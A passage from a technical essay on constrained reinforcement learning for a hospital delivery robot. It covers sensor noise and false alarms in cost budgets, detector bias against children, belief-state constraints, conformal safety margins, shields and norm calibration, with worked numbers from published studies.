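| 0.80 m | 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.95 m | 1 | 0.69 |
| 1.05 m | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1.10 m | 0 | 0.16 |
| 1.16 m | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1.30 m | 0 | 0.001 |

Collecting more data makes the recorded averages more precise but doesn't remove their bias. To keep recorded breaches to 5 per cent of the steps it spends beside people, the robot has to pass them at about 1.16 metres, so the effective norm is about 16 centimetres stricter than the one the hospital chose.

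Charging the cost once per pass can make this worse. A pass that takes four steps at 1.05 metres has a 77 per cent chance of at least one false alarm if the errors at each step are independent, but only a 31 per cent chance if the error stays the same throughout. Designers therefore need to know how the noise changes over time as well as how large it is.

A graded cost reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because the depth of an intrusion can't go below zero. At 1.05 metres, noise can produce positive depths with no negative ones to cancel them, so the average recorded depth is about 2 centimetres instead of zero. At 80 centimetres, noise can raise or lower the recorded depth, so the errors nearly cancel and the average is within a millimetre of the correct 20 centimetres. The bias is therefore concentrated near the limit, where a robot rewarded for short routes will tend to pass.

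The noise does help a yes/no cost in one way. It makes the average recorded cost fall gradually with distance instead of dropping suddenly at one metre, so the robot can learn that 95 centimetres is better than 80.

### False alarms and the budget

Violations are usually rare, so even a small false-alarm rate can swamp them. Take a delivery of 1,000 steps, on 5 of which the robot is really too close to somebody. Its detector catches 90 per cent of violations and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the other steps. On average it records

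0.90 × 5 + 0.01 × 995 = 14.45 breaches.

About 69 per cent of the violations the detector reports never happened. It wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the steps without a violation, but there are 199 such steps for every violation.

A robot that never crowds anybody still records 10 breaches per delivery, so no policy can meet a budget of 5. In PPO-Lagrangian, the multiplier λ rises by an average of at least 5 times its learning rate per round, and it never comes down for long. As λ grows, reward carries less weight in training, until delivering samples stops mattering. Capping λ at a fixed maximum, as in the convergence analysis of *CSPO*, would stop it from growing, but the budget would still be impossible to meet.

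What the robot learns next depends on where the false alarms occur. If they are equally common everywhere, it can't reduce them, and it will accept any delay to avoid the last true violation. If they are more common in some places, such as beside a coat stand that the detector mistakes for a person, it will also avoid those places.

A larger budget leaves room for false alarms, but they reduce the number of true violations it allows. In the navigation tasks that Hazra and colleagues used, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25. With our detector, false alarms would use up about 10 of the 25, and the robot could commit only about 17 true violations. With the same detection rate and no false alarms, it could commit nearly 28. Missed violations loosen the budget, but at these rates they exactly offset the false alarms only if the robot breaks the norm about 91 times in 1,000 steps.

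Sensor noise does less harm to an ordinary reward than to a cost with a budget. If every episode has the same length and the error rates are the same everywhere, the recorded total is 0.89 times the true total, plus 10. This doesn't change the ranking of policies. But a budget compares the total with a fixed number, so the extra 10 can change whether a policy appears to stay within it. Less uniform errors can also change which policy earns the most reward. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) models corruptions that do this.

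The bound that Mestres and colleagues prove for training grows with the bias of the cost estimates. Their proof doesn't cover sensors, but a biased sensor would presumably loosen the bound too. Human evaluators also miss violations and raise false alarms, so the same arithmetic applies to a cost learned from their labels.

### Correcting the count

If designers know the detector's error rates, they can work backwards from the recorded count. They subtract the 10 breaches that perfect conduct would record, then divide by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate:

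(14.45 − 10) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 4.45 / 0.89 = 5

They could equally leave the count alone and raise the budget from 5 to 14.45.

Epidemiologists use the same formula, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator after a 1978 paper, to estimate how many people have a disease from the results of an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) reviews its properties, several of which matter for our robot.

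The corrected count is very noisy. For one delivery, their variance formula gives a standard error of about 4.2 violations, nearly as large as the 5 we are trying to measure. Averaging over the twenty deliveries in a 20,000-step training batch reduces the standard error to about 0.95, so λ will still fluctuate a good deal by chance.

When violations are rare, the correction also depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. The table shows what happens when designers assume 90 per cent detection and 1 per cent false alarms, but the real rates in the corridor differ. The robot actually commits 5 violations in every case.

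| Real detection rate | Real false-alarm rate | Recorded | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 14.5 | 5.0 |
| 80% | 1% | 14.0 | 4.4 |
| 90% | 1.5% | 19.4 | 10.6 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 9.5 | −0.6 |

An error of ten percentage points in the assumed detection rate barely changes the estimated count, but an error of half a point in the false-alarm rate doubles it or makes it negative. If the count is persistently negative, the designers can at least tell that their assumed rates must be wrong.

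Measuring the false-alarm rate requires checking the detector on steps known to be clean. With 1,000 such steps, the uncertainty in the false-alarm rate alone gives the corrected count a standard error of about 3.5 violations per delivery, and recording more deliveries doesn't reduce it. Edwards and colleagues give an example of how serious this can be. In a survey of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 5.3 per cent tested positive for HIV on a rapid test, but the corrected figure was 2.4 per cent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance came from uncertainty in the test's false-positive rate, which an earlier study had measured on only 32 people without HIV.

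Edwards and colleagues consider the lack of suitable error rates perhaps the biggest obstacle to using the formula. Rates measured in one place have to hold wherever they are used. This is a particular problem in training, because each new policy takes the robot to different places. Suppose the robot moves to a darker side of the corridor, where the detector catches only 60 per cent of violations. The robot still crowds people on 5 steps, but the corrected count falls to 3.3, so training favours the darker side.

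#### Correcting each step

*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) applies the same correction to the signal at each step. The errors in a yes/no signal generally don't average zero, although earlier methods had mostly assumed that reward noise does. For our detector, the paper's formula replaces each recorded breach with 0.99/0.89, or about 1.11, and each step without one with −0.01/0.89, or about −0.011. The small negative values cancel the false alarms, so 1,000 steps with 14.45 recorded breaches again add up to 5.

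Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, provably still converges to the best policy with the corrected signal. However, the correction adds variance, so learning takes more data. The upper bound on the amount needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − e₁ − e₂)², where e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates. Our detector's errors raise this bound by a factor of only 1.26. If a detector missed 50 per cent of violations and raised false alarms on 40 per cent of clean steps, the factor would be 100.

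In tests on five Atari games, the correction raised PPO's average score by 84.6 per cent when 10 per cent of the rewards were wrong, and by 80.8 per cent when 30 per cent were. The program can also estimate the error rates by comparing repeated readings of the same situation, as long as the true reward there is always the same. That should work for occasional random errors, but it can't detect the error if a detector mistakes the coat stand for a person every time, because the readings are all the same.

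These experiments were about rewards. For a cost with a budget, the corrected cost would be right on average if the assumed noise rates were accurate, but an error in those rates would shift the effective limit, as in the table above.

### Policies that act on wrong readings

A policy with an accurate training cost can still break the norm if its own input is wrong. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) give the example of a car whose GPS position is wrong. The car plans a route that would be safe from the reported position and drives into a wall. They studied the effect of such errors on reward, but not on a separate cost.

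Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) extended the question to constrained robots in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*. They trained a simulated car, drone and four-legged "ant" with PPO-Lagrangian, using the PID version of the λ update. One task was to run fast between two boundaries without breaking a speed limit, and the other was to circle quickly without leaving a safe area. They then disturbed the readings that the trained policies received, by at most 0.05 per reading for the car and 0.025 for the others. The simulator still calculated cost from the true state, so the results show only the effect of disturbing the policy's input.

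The most damaging errors were those chosen to maximize either the cost or the reward. The table gives the higher of the two resulting costs. In robust training, the robot was also exposed to cost-raising errors while it was learning. The last column shows how much this training reduced the reward the robot earned when its readings were correct.

| Robot and task | Ordinary training, correct readings | Ordinary training, worst-case errors | Robust training, worst-case errors | Reward lost through robust training |
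|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, run | 0.2 | 184.1 | 0.02 | 10% |
| Drone, run | 0.0 | 79.0 | 13.5 | 24% |
| Ant, run | 1.3 | 120.7 | 5.3 | 12% |
| Car, circle | 1.3 | 89.2 | 9.0 | 40% |
| Drone, circle | 4.6 | 24.1 | 11.2 | 56% |
| Ant, circle | 4.5 | 80.6 | 9.0 | 35% |

The car's cost in the running task rose from almost nothing to 184. It varied so little between runs that the car was probably breaking a limit at almost every step. Yet the car's reward also rose, from 561 to 625. A hospital that judged its robot mainly by delivery times could miss this kind of failure, because the robot would appear to be improving.

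#### Why the best policies are fragile

Liu and colleagues explain the link between reward and cost using *tempting* policies, which earn more reward than the best policy within the budget. A tempting policy must be over budget, because no policy within the budget can earn more than the best one. So any error that raises the robot's reward above that of the best policy within the budget also pushes its cost over the budget.

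They also prove that whenever tempting policies exist, the best permitted policy in a slightly enlarged class uses exactly the whole budget on average. Our robot did this when it made 20 per cent of its passes narrow. Any error that leads to more narrow passes would then put it over budget. Similarly, a robot that has learned to pass at exactly one metre will pass at 95 centimetres if people appear five centimetres further away than they are.

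The damage a sensor error does depends on its size and on how sharply the policy's choices change with the sensor's readings. Liu and colleagues derive a bound that grows with the product of the two. A robot that slows gradually as it approaches somebody is less vulnerable to such errors than one that travels at full speed until the reading falls to 1.2 metres and then stops.

Liu and colleagues chose each error with knowledge of the policy, so these figures don't show what ordinary sensor noise would do. Random errors within the same range raised costs much less in most tasks. But training with random noise gave little protection against the worst case. The car trained that way still had a cost of about 184 in the running task. Three other constrained algorithms were also vulnerable, so the weakness isn't limited to PPO-Lagrangian.

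#### Later work

Observation noise was still an open problem in 2026. *TCRL* (2026) calls it a significant challenge to safety and trains an extra network to estimate the highest total cost that observation errors of a given size could cause.

*CORE-RL* (2026) examines random noise, which is closer to what a working sensor produces. It tests policies, including ones trained with PPO-Lagrangian, under nine combinations of noise in their readings and actions, and checks whether their failure rate is reliably below 5 per cent. It runs 10,000 simulated episodes for each combination. A physical robot making 50 hospital deliveries a day would need almost five years to complete all 90,000.

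Noise doesn't always lead to violations. *When to Localize?* (2024) studied a simulated robot that had to decide when to stop and measure its position while keeping its risk of failure under a limit. The robot tracked its uncertainty about its position, and its success rate stayed roughly constant as observation noise increased.

### People the detector misses

Person detectors miss some groups more often than others, and the evidence is clearest for children. So far we have assumed the same error rate for everyone.

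Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, tested the 24 best methods from a leading benchmark and found that all of them missed children more often than adults. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, repeated the comparison with eight neural-network detectors on four sets of street images. They included only people at least 50 pixels tall and hardly hidden from view. On average the detectors missed 43.9 per cent of children and 23.8 per cent of adults. At night the figures were 63.2 and 37.7 per cent.

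All eight detectors had a significant gap between their miss rates for children and adults. A more accurate detector misses fewer children but doesn't necessarily narrow the gap. Faster R-CNN, one of the most accurate, missed 5.2 per cent of adults but 26.1 per cent of children, five times the rate.

The differences by gender and skin tone were much smaller. Detectors missed women about 1 percentage point more often than men overall, and about 3 points more often at night. The average gap between people with light and dark skin was under half a point. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) cites an earlier finding that detectors miss people with darker skin more often, so the results seem to depend on the detectors and images. The paper also compares miss rates by the position of people's legs and elbows, the direction they are facing and which joints are hidden. The same comparison would be worth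 making in a hospital, where many people sit in wheelchairs, lean on walking frames or lie in bed.

Li and colleagues think the gap for children is largely because they take up less of the picture. If so, the gap may be smaller in a corridor, where the robot is closer to people than a car usually is. The street figures don't apply directly to an indoor robot, but they are good enough to show how a gap of that size would affect a budget.

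Suppose the robot's cost comes from a detector that catches 56 per cent of narrow passes by children and 76 per cent of narrow passes by adults. In the earlier example, a narrow pass earned 3 more reward than a wide one. The robot therefore gains about 5.4 reward per unit of *recorded* cost by crowding a child and 3.9 by crowding an adult, so the best policy uses its budget on children first. If half the people the robot meets are children, a budget of 0.2 recorded narrow passes per delivery lets it crowd 71 per cent of the children and none of the adults. That is about 0.36 actual narrow passes per delivery, nearly twice what the hospital intended.

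The robot can learn this without recognising children, because close passes on the children's ward have a lower average cost than those elsewhere. If the same detector supplies the policy's input, the robot will also crowd some children because it hasn't detected them.

The monitor's log would also hide the problem. If the robot made ten close passes to children and ten to adults, the log would show about 5.6 and 7.6. Correcting both with the overall detection rate of 66 per cent gives 8.5 and 11.5, which wrongly suggests that the robot made more close passes to adults. Edwards and colleagues explain that when error rates differ between groups, the correction has to use each group's own rates. The hospital would therefore need recordings of the robot among children, with every close pass marked by hand.

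## Keeping a norm when the readings are uncertain

A hospital can make its robot allow for sensor errors that can't be eliminated. Training with simulated noise requires a realistic simulation of the sensor. Reasoning with probabilities requires the sensor's error rates, while a margin based on past mistakes requires only a record of those mistakes. A shield, which allows only actions it can verify are safe, can build on either the probabilities or the margin.

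### Training with simulated noise

The simplest remedy is to add noise to the policy's readings in the simulator while still computing the cost from the true state, so the robot learns to leave more room. With the 10-centimetre noise from the earlier example, a robot that steers by one reading per pass has to aim for a distance of about 1.16 metres to keep breaches to 5 per cent of passes.

This works only if the simulated errors resemble the real ones in size and duration. If errors in the corridor are twice as large as in the simulator, a robot that aims for 1.16 metres comes too close on 21 per cent of passes. A policy with a memory can average four readings, which halves the error if the readings are independent, so in the simulator it learns to aim for 1.08 metres. If the real sensor makes the same error four times in a row, averaging doesn't reduce the error, and the robot again comes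 too close on 21 per cent of passes. The simulator should therefore include errors that last for a whole encounter, such as a failure to detect a person at all.

Designers can also add noise when they train the network that interprets the camera images. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) did this in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, using slightly noisy, flipped and recoloured images, but their results don't isolate the effect of the noise. Liu and colleagues' tests showed that random noise does little to protect against the worst errors.

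### Constraints on the belief state

A robot that knows its sensor's error rates can work out how likely it is to break a norm. The formal setting is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has the same states, actions and rewards as before, but the robot never sees the state s. It receives an observation o, whose probability in each state is O(o | s). From its observations and actions it keeps a *belief state* b, which gives every possible state a probability. Christoffersen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents*, give the standard update, which for a finite number of states is

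b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, so the sum gives the predicted probability of each new state before the robot takes another reading. Multiplying by O(o | s′) then gives more weight to the states that would explain the new reading, and the sign ∝ means the results are scaled to add up to 1. The belief can replace the state in an ordinary CMDP, and the cost of an action becomes its expected cost under the belief, Σₛ b(s) c(s, a).

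#### Enter or look first

Suppose our robot may not enter a doorway while somebody is in it, and the hospital accepts at most a 5 per cent risk of breaking this norm at each entry. The robot is 80 per cent sure that the doorway is empty. Entering would carry a 20 per cent risk, so it may not enter yet.

It can spend two seconds pointing its camera at the doorway. The camera reports "clear" for 95 per cent of empty doorways and, wrongly, for 10 per cent of occupied ones. If it reports "clear", the probability that the doorway is empty becomes

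(0.95 × 0.80) / (0.95 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20) = 0.76 / 0.78 = 97.4 per cent

If the camera reports "empty", the risk that somebody is inside falls to 2.6 per cent, and the robot may go in. If the camera reports "occupied", the probability that the room is empty falls to 0.04/0.22, or 18 per cent, and the robot waits. Over many such doorways, a robot that looks first walks in on somebody 2 per cent of the time instead of 20, and waits needlessly 4 per cent of the time.

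If the 5 per cent limit applied to the *average* risk, the robot could skip the look at one doorway in six, because ⅙ × 20 + ⅚ × 2 = 5. Training would favour this because looking takes time. A limit on the risk under each belief prevents it.

A reading also becomes less reliable as time passes. If there is a 3 per cent chance that somebody steps into the doorway before the robot gets there, the probability that it is clear drops from 97.4 per cent to 94.5, and the robot has to look again from closer. A second look helps less than the formula suggests if it repeats the first one's mistake. A camera that can't see a child behind the door frame will report "clear" both times, and the robot will wrongly become more confident.

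#### Learning to wait for information

Keeping a belief up to date from camera images is difficult in a large building. Christoffersen and colleagues trained a network to act as if it kept such a belief. In a simulator, the network learns from images alone to imitate a planner that keeps an explicit belief. In their test game, the robot searches a set of rooms for a hint that identifies one of three markers on the floor, then makes a single irreversible guess. Touching a wall or guessing before it knows the answer counts as a failure.

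The trained network succeeded in over 90 per cent of games. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with large penalties for walls and inappropriate guesses, never succeeded in more than 5 per cent. One robot trained this way found the hint nearly every time but didn't learn to use it. The comparison is limited because each method had only one training run and none trained under a cost limit. The network had trained on floor plans with three to six rooms. Its success rate fell to 80 per cent with eight rooms, 50 per cent with twelve and 36 per cent with eighteen, and a hospital floor may have even more rooms.

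Christoffersen and colleagues also point out that a robot may learn to skip a question if it can predict the answer. In their example, the robot fetches an umbrella without finding out what its user needs. A limit on the belief doesn't prevent this. If the norm is to ask before entering a patient's room, a robot that enters without asking breaks it, even if it is 97 per cent sure the patient would agree.

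### Margins from past errors

Conformal prediction can set a safety margin even when nobody knows the sensor's error rates or how people in the corridor will move next, as is often the case. The robot predicts where a person will be, then records how far the prediction was from where the person went. With 99 recorded errors, it uses the 90th smallest as its margin to cover at least 90 per cent of new cases. If that margin is 30 centimetres and the norm is to stay 1 metre from people, the robot keeps 1.3 metres from each predicted position.

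The guarantee requires new encounters to be *exchangeable* with the recorded ones, meaning that their order makes no difference to the statistics. People who react to the robot break this condition. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a circular dependence in which the margin shapes the policy, the policy changes how pedestrians behave, and their behaviour determines the margin the robot needs. For example, a pedestrian who crosses in front of a slow car won't do so when the car accelerates. In constrained training the policy changes at every update, so a margin measured under one policy may be wrong for the next.

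One remedy is to start with a very wide margin, record how people respond, and add an allowance for how much their behaviour could change under the next policy. This keeps the guarantee through each policy change, but only if somebody can bound how strongly people react to the robot.

#### Adjusting the margin as the robot goes

Another way is to keep correcting the margin while the robot works. Let q be the margin in metres. A *miss* is a prediction whose error turns out to be larger than q. With a target of 90 per cent coverage and a step of 0.05, the update is

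q ← q + 0.05 × (miss − 0.10)

where "miss" is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. The margin therefore grows by 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 metres after a miss and shrinks by 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 metres after anything else. One miss cancels nine successes, so the margin holds steady when exactly one prediction in ten misses. With more misses it grows and with fewer it shrinks.

Adding up all the changes over T predictions gives

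share of misses = 0.10 + (final q − initial q) / (0.05 × T)

The last term fades because the margin q stays within bounds. If no error exceeds one metre, a margin above one metre produces no misses, so it shrinks, and a negative margin always misses, so it grows. This keeps q within about 1.05 metres of its starting value. The share of misses is therefore within about 2 percentage points of 10 per cent after 1,000 predictions, and within about 0.2 points after 10,000, however people behave.

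This is an average over time and doesn't hold for each person or moment. Suppose the robot makes 90 predictions about adults walking in straight lines and 10 about children who run. If its margin covers every adult and no child, its coverage is exactly 90 per cent. Misses can also cluster. Overnight, when the corridor is quiet, the margin might shrink to 5 centimetres. If prediction errors then rise to 50 centimetres during visiting hours, the robot misses ten times in a row before its margin is wide enough.

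Not every miss is a breach of the norm, because the person may have moved away from the robot. But the update is the same as if the person had stepped into its path. Yao and colleagues' crowd robot used margins of this general kind.

### Shields for imperfect perception

An ordinary action filter treats its position estimates as correct. Four recent designs are meant to account for errors in those estimates. Two of them, belief barrier functions and CoCoNav, have been tested on physical robots, but neither has a reported success or violation rate in those tests.

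#### Belief barrier functions

*Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) represents the robot's belief about its position by thousands of particles, each a guess at where the robot is. One controller steers towards the goal and another seeks out informative readings. A safety filter then makes the smallest change to their combined command that keeps a chosen share of the particles out of forbidden areas. With 8,000 particles and a level of 99 per cent, the command has to be safe for 7,921 of them.

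They tested the parts separately in two simulated problems, with 100 runs each. In the first, the robot moves along a line and gets its best readings right at the edge of the forbidden area. In the second, it moves on a plane and measures its distance from an antenna. The table gives the shares of runs that reached the goal, that stayed safe, and that did both.

| Parts in use | Line: goal / safe / both | Antenna: goal / safe / both |
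|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 51% / 100% / 51% | 53% / 37% / 33% |
| Steering and filter | 51% / 100% / 51% | 5% / 98% / 5% |
| Steering and information gathering | 100% / 3% / 3% | 97% / 41% / 40% |
| All three | 99% / 100% / 99% | 95% / 98% / 95% |

In the antenna problem, the filter alone kept the robot safe but left it almost unable to do its task. The robot reached the goal only when it also looked for information. With two existing planners for constrained POMDPs, the robot stayed safe and reached the goal in at most 56 per cent of runs in the line problem and in none in the antenna problem.

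The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. If each interval between readings is safe with probability 99 per cent, the probability that 50 intervals are all safe is at least 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. In a third problem, where the robot could find its position only by bumping into walls, Vahs and colleagues had to lower the required probability for each interval from 99 to 90 per cent because the robot would not otherwise have moved. Over a ten-second run with five readings a second, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is then only 0.5 per cent. The robot stayed safe in 87 to 97 per cent of runs, depending on the settings.

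Vahs and colleagues report two hardware scenarios using a platform that floats over a smooth floor on air bearings, as a stand-in for a robot whose cameras have failed inside a spacecraft. The platform found its position by touching the walls, and in one scenario it then passed through a narrow corridor to its goal. Their robot was uncertain about its own position, whereas ours is also uncertain about people, whom it can't locate by touch.

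#### Conformal shielding

In Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues' design, the camera network gives a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The shield permits an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set. In our corridor, the set might contain "somebody on the left" and "somebody on the right". Passing on the left and passing on the right are each acceptable in only one of these states, so the shield permits neither.

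They tested it on a simulated wheeled robot representing an aircraft that must follow the centre line of a taxiway. The network classified each camera image as one of 15 combinations of position and heading. Raising the required probability from 95 to 99 or 99.5 per cent made the robot leave the taxiway less often, but the sets grew and the robot more often reached a state with no permitted action. At 95 per cent, it could complete more runs than with a shield that used only the network's most likely estimate. At the higher levels it tended to complete fewer, because it got stuck so often.

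Scarbro and colleagues had hoped to prove that each permitted action is safe with the chosen probability, but left the proof to future work. The images used to set the size of the sets came from random positions on the taxiway, but a shielded robot visits positions in different proportions.

#### Interval POMDP shielding

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026), a follow-up by two of the same researchers, avoids that dependence by estimating the network's error rates separately for each state. A new policy changes how often the robot visits a state, but not how often the network misreads it. Because the estimates come from limited data, the method replaces each one with a confidence interval. The shield tracks every belief consistent with the intervals and permits an action only if it is acceptable with high enough probability under all of those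 beliefs.

In the doorway example, suppose the camera's rates of 95 and 10 per cent come from 80 recordings. It classified 38 of 40 empty doorways as clear, and 4 of 40 occupied ones. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are then roughly 83 to 99 per cent and 3 to 24 per cent. After one "clear" reading, the probability that the doorway is empty could be anywhere from 93.4 to 99.3 per cent. The risk that it is occupied may be as high as 6.6 per cent, so the shield keeps the robot out, although the best estimate of that risk was 2.6 per cent. With ten times as many recordings and the same rates, the highest risk is about 3.5 per cent and the robot may enter. A hospital can therefore give its robot more freedom by labelling more data.

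Tracking all those beliefs exactly is intractable, so the shield encloses them in a simpler, larger set. Even that is too slow for the largest of Scarbro and Mangal's four benchmark problems. A faster version based on sampling handles bigger problems but loses the guarantee. Scarbro and Mangal report better safety than existing shields. The intervals are valid only while conditions stay the same. If the bulb above the doorway fails, the camera's error rates may move outside them.

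#### CoCoNav

The last design deals with errors in predicting what people will do. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for the running total of misses to the margin update above, much as Stooke and colleagues' controller does for λ. Its planner discourages crowding people but doesn't forbid it, so it can still propose a path when none is perfectly safe. A separate check then tests the path against the margins. If the path fails, the robot tests a set of other moves, such as holding still, slowing down or braking in a turn. If none passes, it brakes anyway and records that it had no certified action.

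They prove that the share of moments at which the robot is too close to somebody is at most

δ + r + (share with an untracked person) + (share with no certified action)

where δ is the target share of misses and r shrinks over time. It shrinks slowly. If one of the method's constants is set to 1, r is still about 17 percentage points after 10,000 steps. The bound is candid about the moments when the robot had nothing safe to do, but a robot that is often in that position gets little assurance from it.

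In simulation, a robot using CoCoNav crossed a 10-metre square among 4, 8 or 12 pedestrians, with ten runs for each of nine settings. In every setting, it arrived in time in at least 80 per cent of runs and collided in at most 10 per cent. A rival planner that treated its conformal margins as hard limits often took detours. Against an oncoming crowd of eight, it took 102 seconds on average, compared with 39 for CoCoNav, and never arrived in time.

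The rival's wide margins did make it somewhat safer. In a separate test among eight people walking in all directions, the rival collided in 10 per cent of runs and arrived in 20 per cent, while CoCoNav collided in 20 per cent and arrived in all of them (a run can count as both). Guo and colleagues also ran CoCoNav on a four-legged robot with a laser scanner and a camera.

CoCoNav doesn't cover errors in the readings themselves, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. It checks each prediction against the tracker's later reading of the person's position. If the tracker always places people 20 centimetres too far away, the prediction and the later reading agree, so the margin doesn't grow.

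### When the margins leave no room

Every stage of a robot's software can add its own margin, and the margins add up. Say the corridor is 2.4 metres wide. A nurse half a metre across stands against one wall, and a robot of the same width keeps to the other, which leaves 1.4 metres between them. The one-metre norm allows the robot to pass. Now the designers add 16 centimetres for sensor noise, 30 for errors in predicting the nurse's movements and 10 for errors in the robot's own position. The robot now needs a gap of 1.56 metres, so it doesn't pass.

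Some of that is double counting. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, they rarely all reach their limits together. The combined margin is then √(16² + 30² + 10²), or about 35 centimetres, and the robot can pass with 5 centimetres to spare. Designers could also measure the total error directly, by comparing the gap the robot planned with the actual gap, measured using marks on the floor. Adding a filter to a policy trained with simulated noise also causes double counting, because the policy already aims for 1.16 metres and the filter allows for the noise again.

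CoCoNav's margin also grows with the number of people in view. CoCoNav tracks a single error for the whole group, the square root of the sum of everyone's squared prediction errors, and applies the resulting margin to each person. If every prediction is off by 10 centimetres, the margin has to be 20 centimetres for four people and about 35 for twelve, even though no one has become harder to predict.

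#### Stopping can be a breach

The usual answer is that a robot in doubt should stop or gather more information. Stopping often only causes a delay, and Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues suggest that a system with no permitted action can hand control to a person. The antenna results are good evidence for gathering information, since it let a robot that had been safe but stuck arrive nearly every time.

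In the published tests of CoCoNav, the belief barrier functions and the conformal shield, a stationary robot can count as late, stuck or unsuccessful, but never as breaking a norm. In a hospital, standing still can break one. Suppose our robot has stopped in a doorway because it is only 80 per cent sure that the space beyond is empty, and a stretcher comes up behind it. Going forward carries a 20 per cent risk of crowding somebody, and staying is certain to block the stretcher. If the limit on each risk is 5 per cent, no action is permitted.

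Looking takes two seconds and usually solves the problem, because the camera will report "clear" 78 per cent of the time. If it reports "occupied", the robot must either risk a close pass or block the stretcher. A shield that brakes by default will always block the stretcher, although nobody decided that this was less bad. If the hospital regards blocking a stretcher as ten times as bad as a close pass, the robot should creep forward, because an 82 per cent chance of a breach with weight 1 is much better than a certain breach with weight 10. The shield should therefore give braking a weight too, and fall back on the least bad action available.

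Gathering more information can also break norms. To check whether a patient is behind a curtain, the robot may have to move its camera past the curtain, and asking aloud at three in the morning would wake the ward.

It is better for the robot to resolve the doubt before it enters the doorway. A robot that waits in an alcove a few metres back blocks nobody while it looks. Designers can build this in by letting the robot enter a narrow place only when it is sure enough that it can leave at the other end. Some safety filters similarly require every plan to end in a state where the robot can remain safely. Guo and colleagues consider such requirements hard to meet in a moving crowd, so CoCoNav records its failures instead. Those records would also be useful in a hospital, where staff could send the robot another way if most of the failures came from one doorway.

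## Setting the limits with the people affected

Margins and shields help a robot keep a metre away from people, but they can't establish whether those people want that distance. *Norm calibration* means adjusting the cost boundary and the budget so that the robot's permitted behaviour matches what the people affected accept. It differs from sensor calibration, which makes a reading of one metre correspond to a real metre, and from probability calibration, which makes predicted probabilities match how often things happen. For example, if a robot rates a hundred doorways as 80 per cent likely to be empty, about eighty of them should be empty. A robot with well-calibrated sensors and probabilities can still pass closer to people than they like.

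### The boundary and the budget

The boundary is where the cost begins, such as one metre from a person. The robot's log can't show that the boundary or the budget is right, because it only records breaches of a boundary somebody has already chosen.

Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose the distance people want a passing robot to keep is normally distributed, with a mean of 1.0 metres and a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. Each person minds a pass closer than their preferred distance. One robot has a boundary of 1 metre and a budget of zero, and passes everybody at exactly 1 metre. Another has a boundary of 1.33 metres, which it may break in one encounter out of five. It passes at 0.9 metres in that encounter and at 1.33 metres in the other four.

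| Robot (invented numbers) | Encounters with a recorded violation | Encounters in which the person minds |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary 1 m, no violations allowed | 0% | 50% |
| Boundary 1.33 m, one violation in five allowed | 20% | 18% |

The robot with the perfect record bothers nearly three times as many people. Training also tends to use the whole budget whenever breaches save time, so meeting a budget exactly isn't evidence that the budget is right either. To find out whether the limits are right, somebody has to ask people or watch how they react.

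### Finding out which norms people hold

A hospital first needs to know which norms apply in its corridors. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) count an instruction as a norm only if enough members of a community demand it of one another and follow it. They also give each norm a force that can range from −1 for the strongest prohibition to +1 for the strongest requirement.

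Two studies tested different ways of collecting norms. In the first, 80 people recruited online looked at pictures of places such as a library or a restaurant. They had a minute per picture to type everything people are supposed to do there, or everything people are not allowed to do. In the second, 100 people judged whether each of 14 actions was required, or forbidden, in a pictured place. Half of the actions came from the earlier list for that place and half from the lists for other places. For requirements, people said yes to over 90 per cent of the actions that belonged to the place and about half of those that didn't. For prohibitions, the figures were roughly 80 and 70 per cent, so people were much worse at telling which prohibitions belonged to the place.

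This is awkward for constrained training, where most costs express prohibitions. Staff will probably give shorter and vaguer answers when asked what a robot must not do in their corridor than when asked what it should do. Designers can also use answers about what the robot should do, as with the chime at blind corners.

The collected norms are only a starting list. Next, the program proposes a plan, such as taking medication to a patient's room, and people from the community where the robot will work correct it. They might add that the robot should announce itself before it enters. For a nursing assistant, Malle and colleagues would also consult training materials, hospital manuals and stakeholders.

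They say they have yet to test the method fully. The pictures also showed people in roles such as waitress, and a community may expect something different from a robot. The method measures how strongly people hold a norm, which helps in ranking conflicting norms. It doesn't provide a budget, and nobody in these studies said how often a robot may fail to announce itself.

### How close is too close

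In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026) let 41 people stop a humanoid robot when it had come as close as they found comfortable. Each participant sat in a chair while the robot, which was 1.18 metres tall, walked towards them at 0.4 metres per second, and they clicked a mouse to stop it. Everyone did this eight times, across four positions of the robot's arms and two rooms, 2.5 and 5 metres wide.

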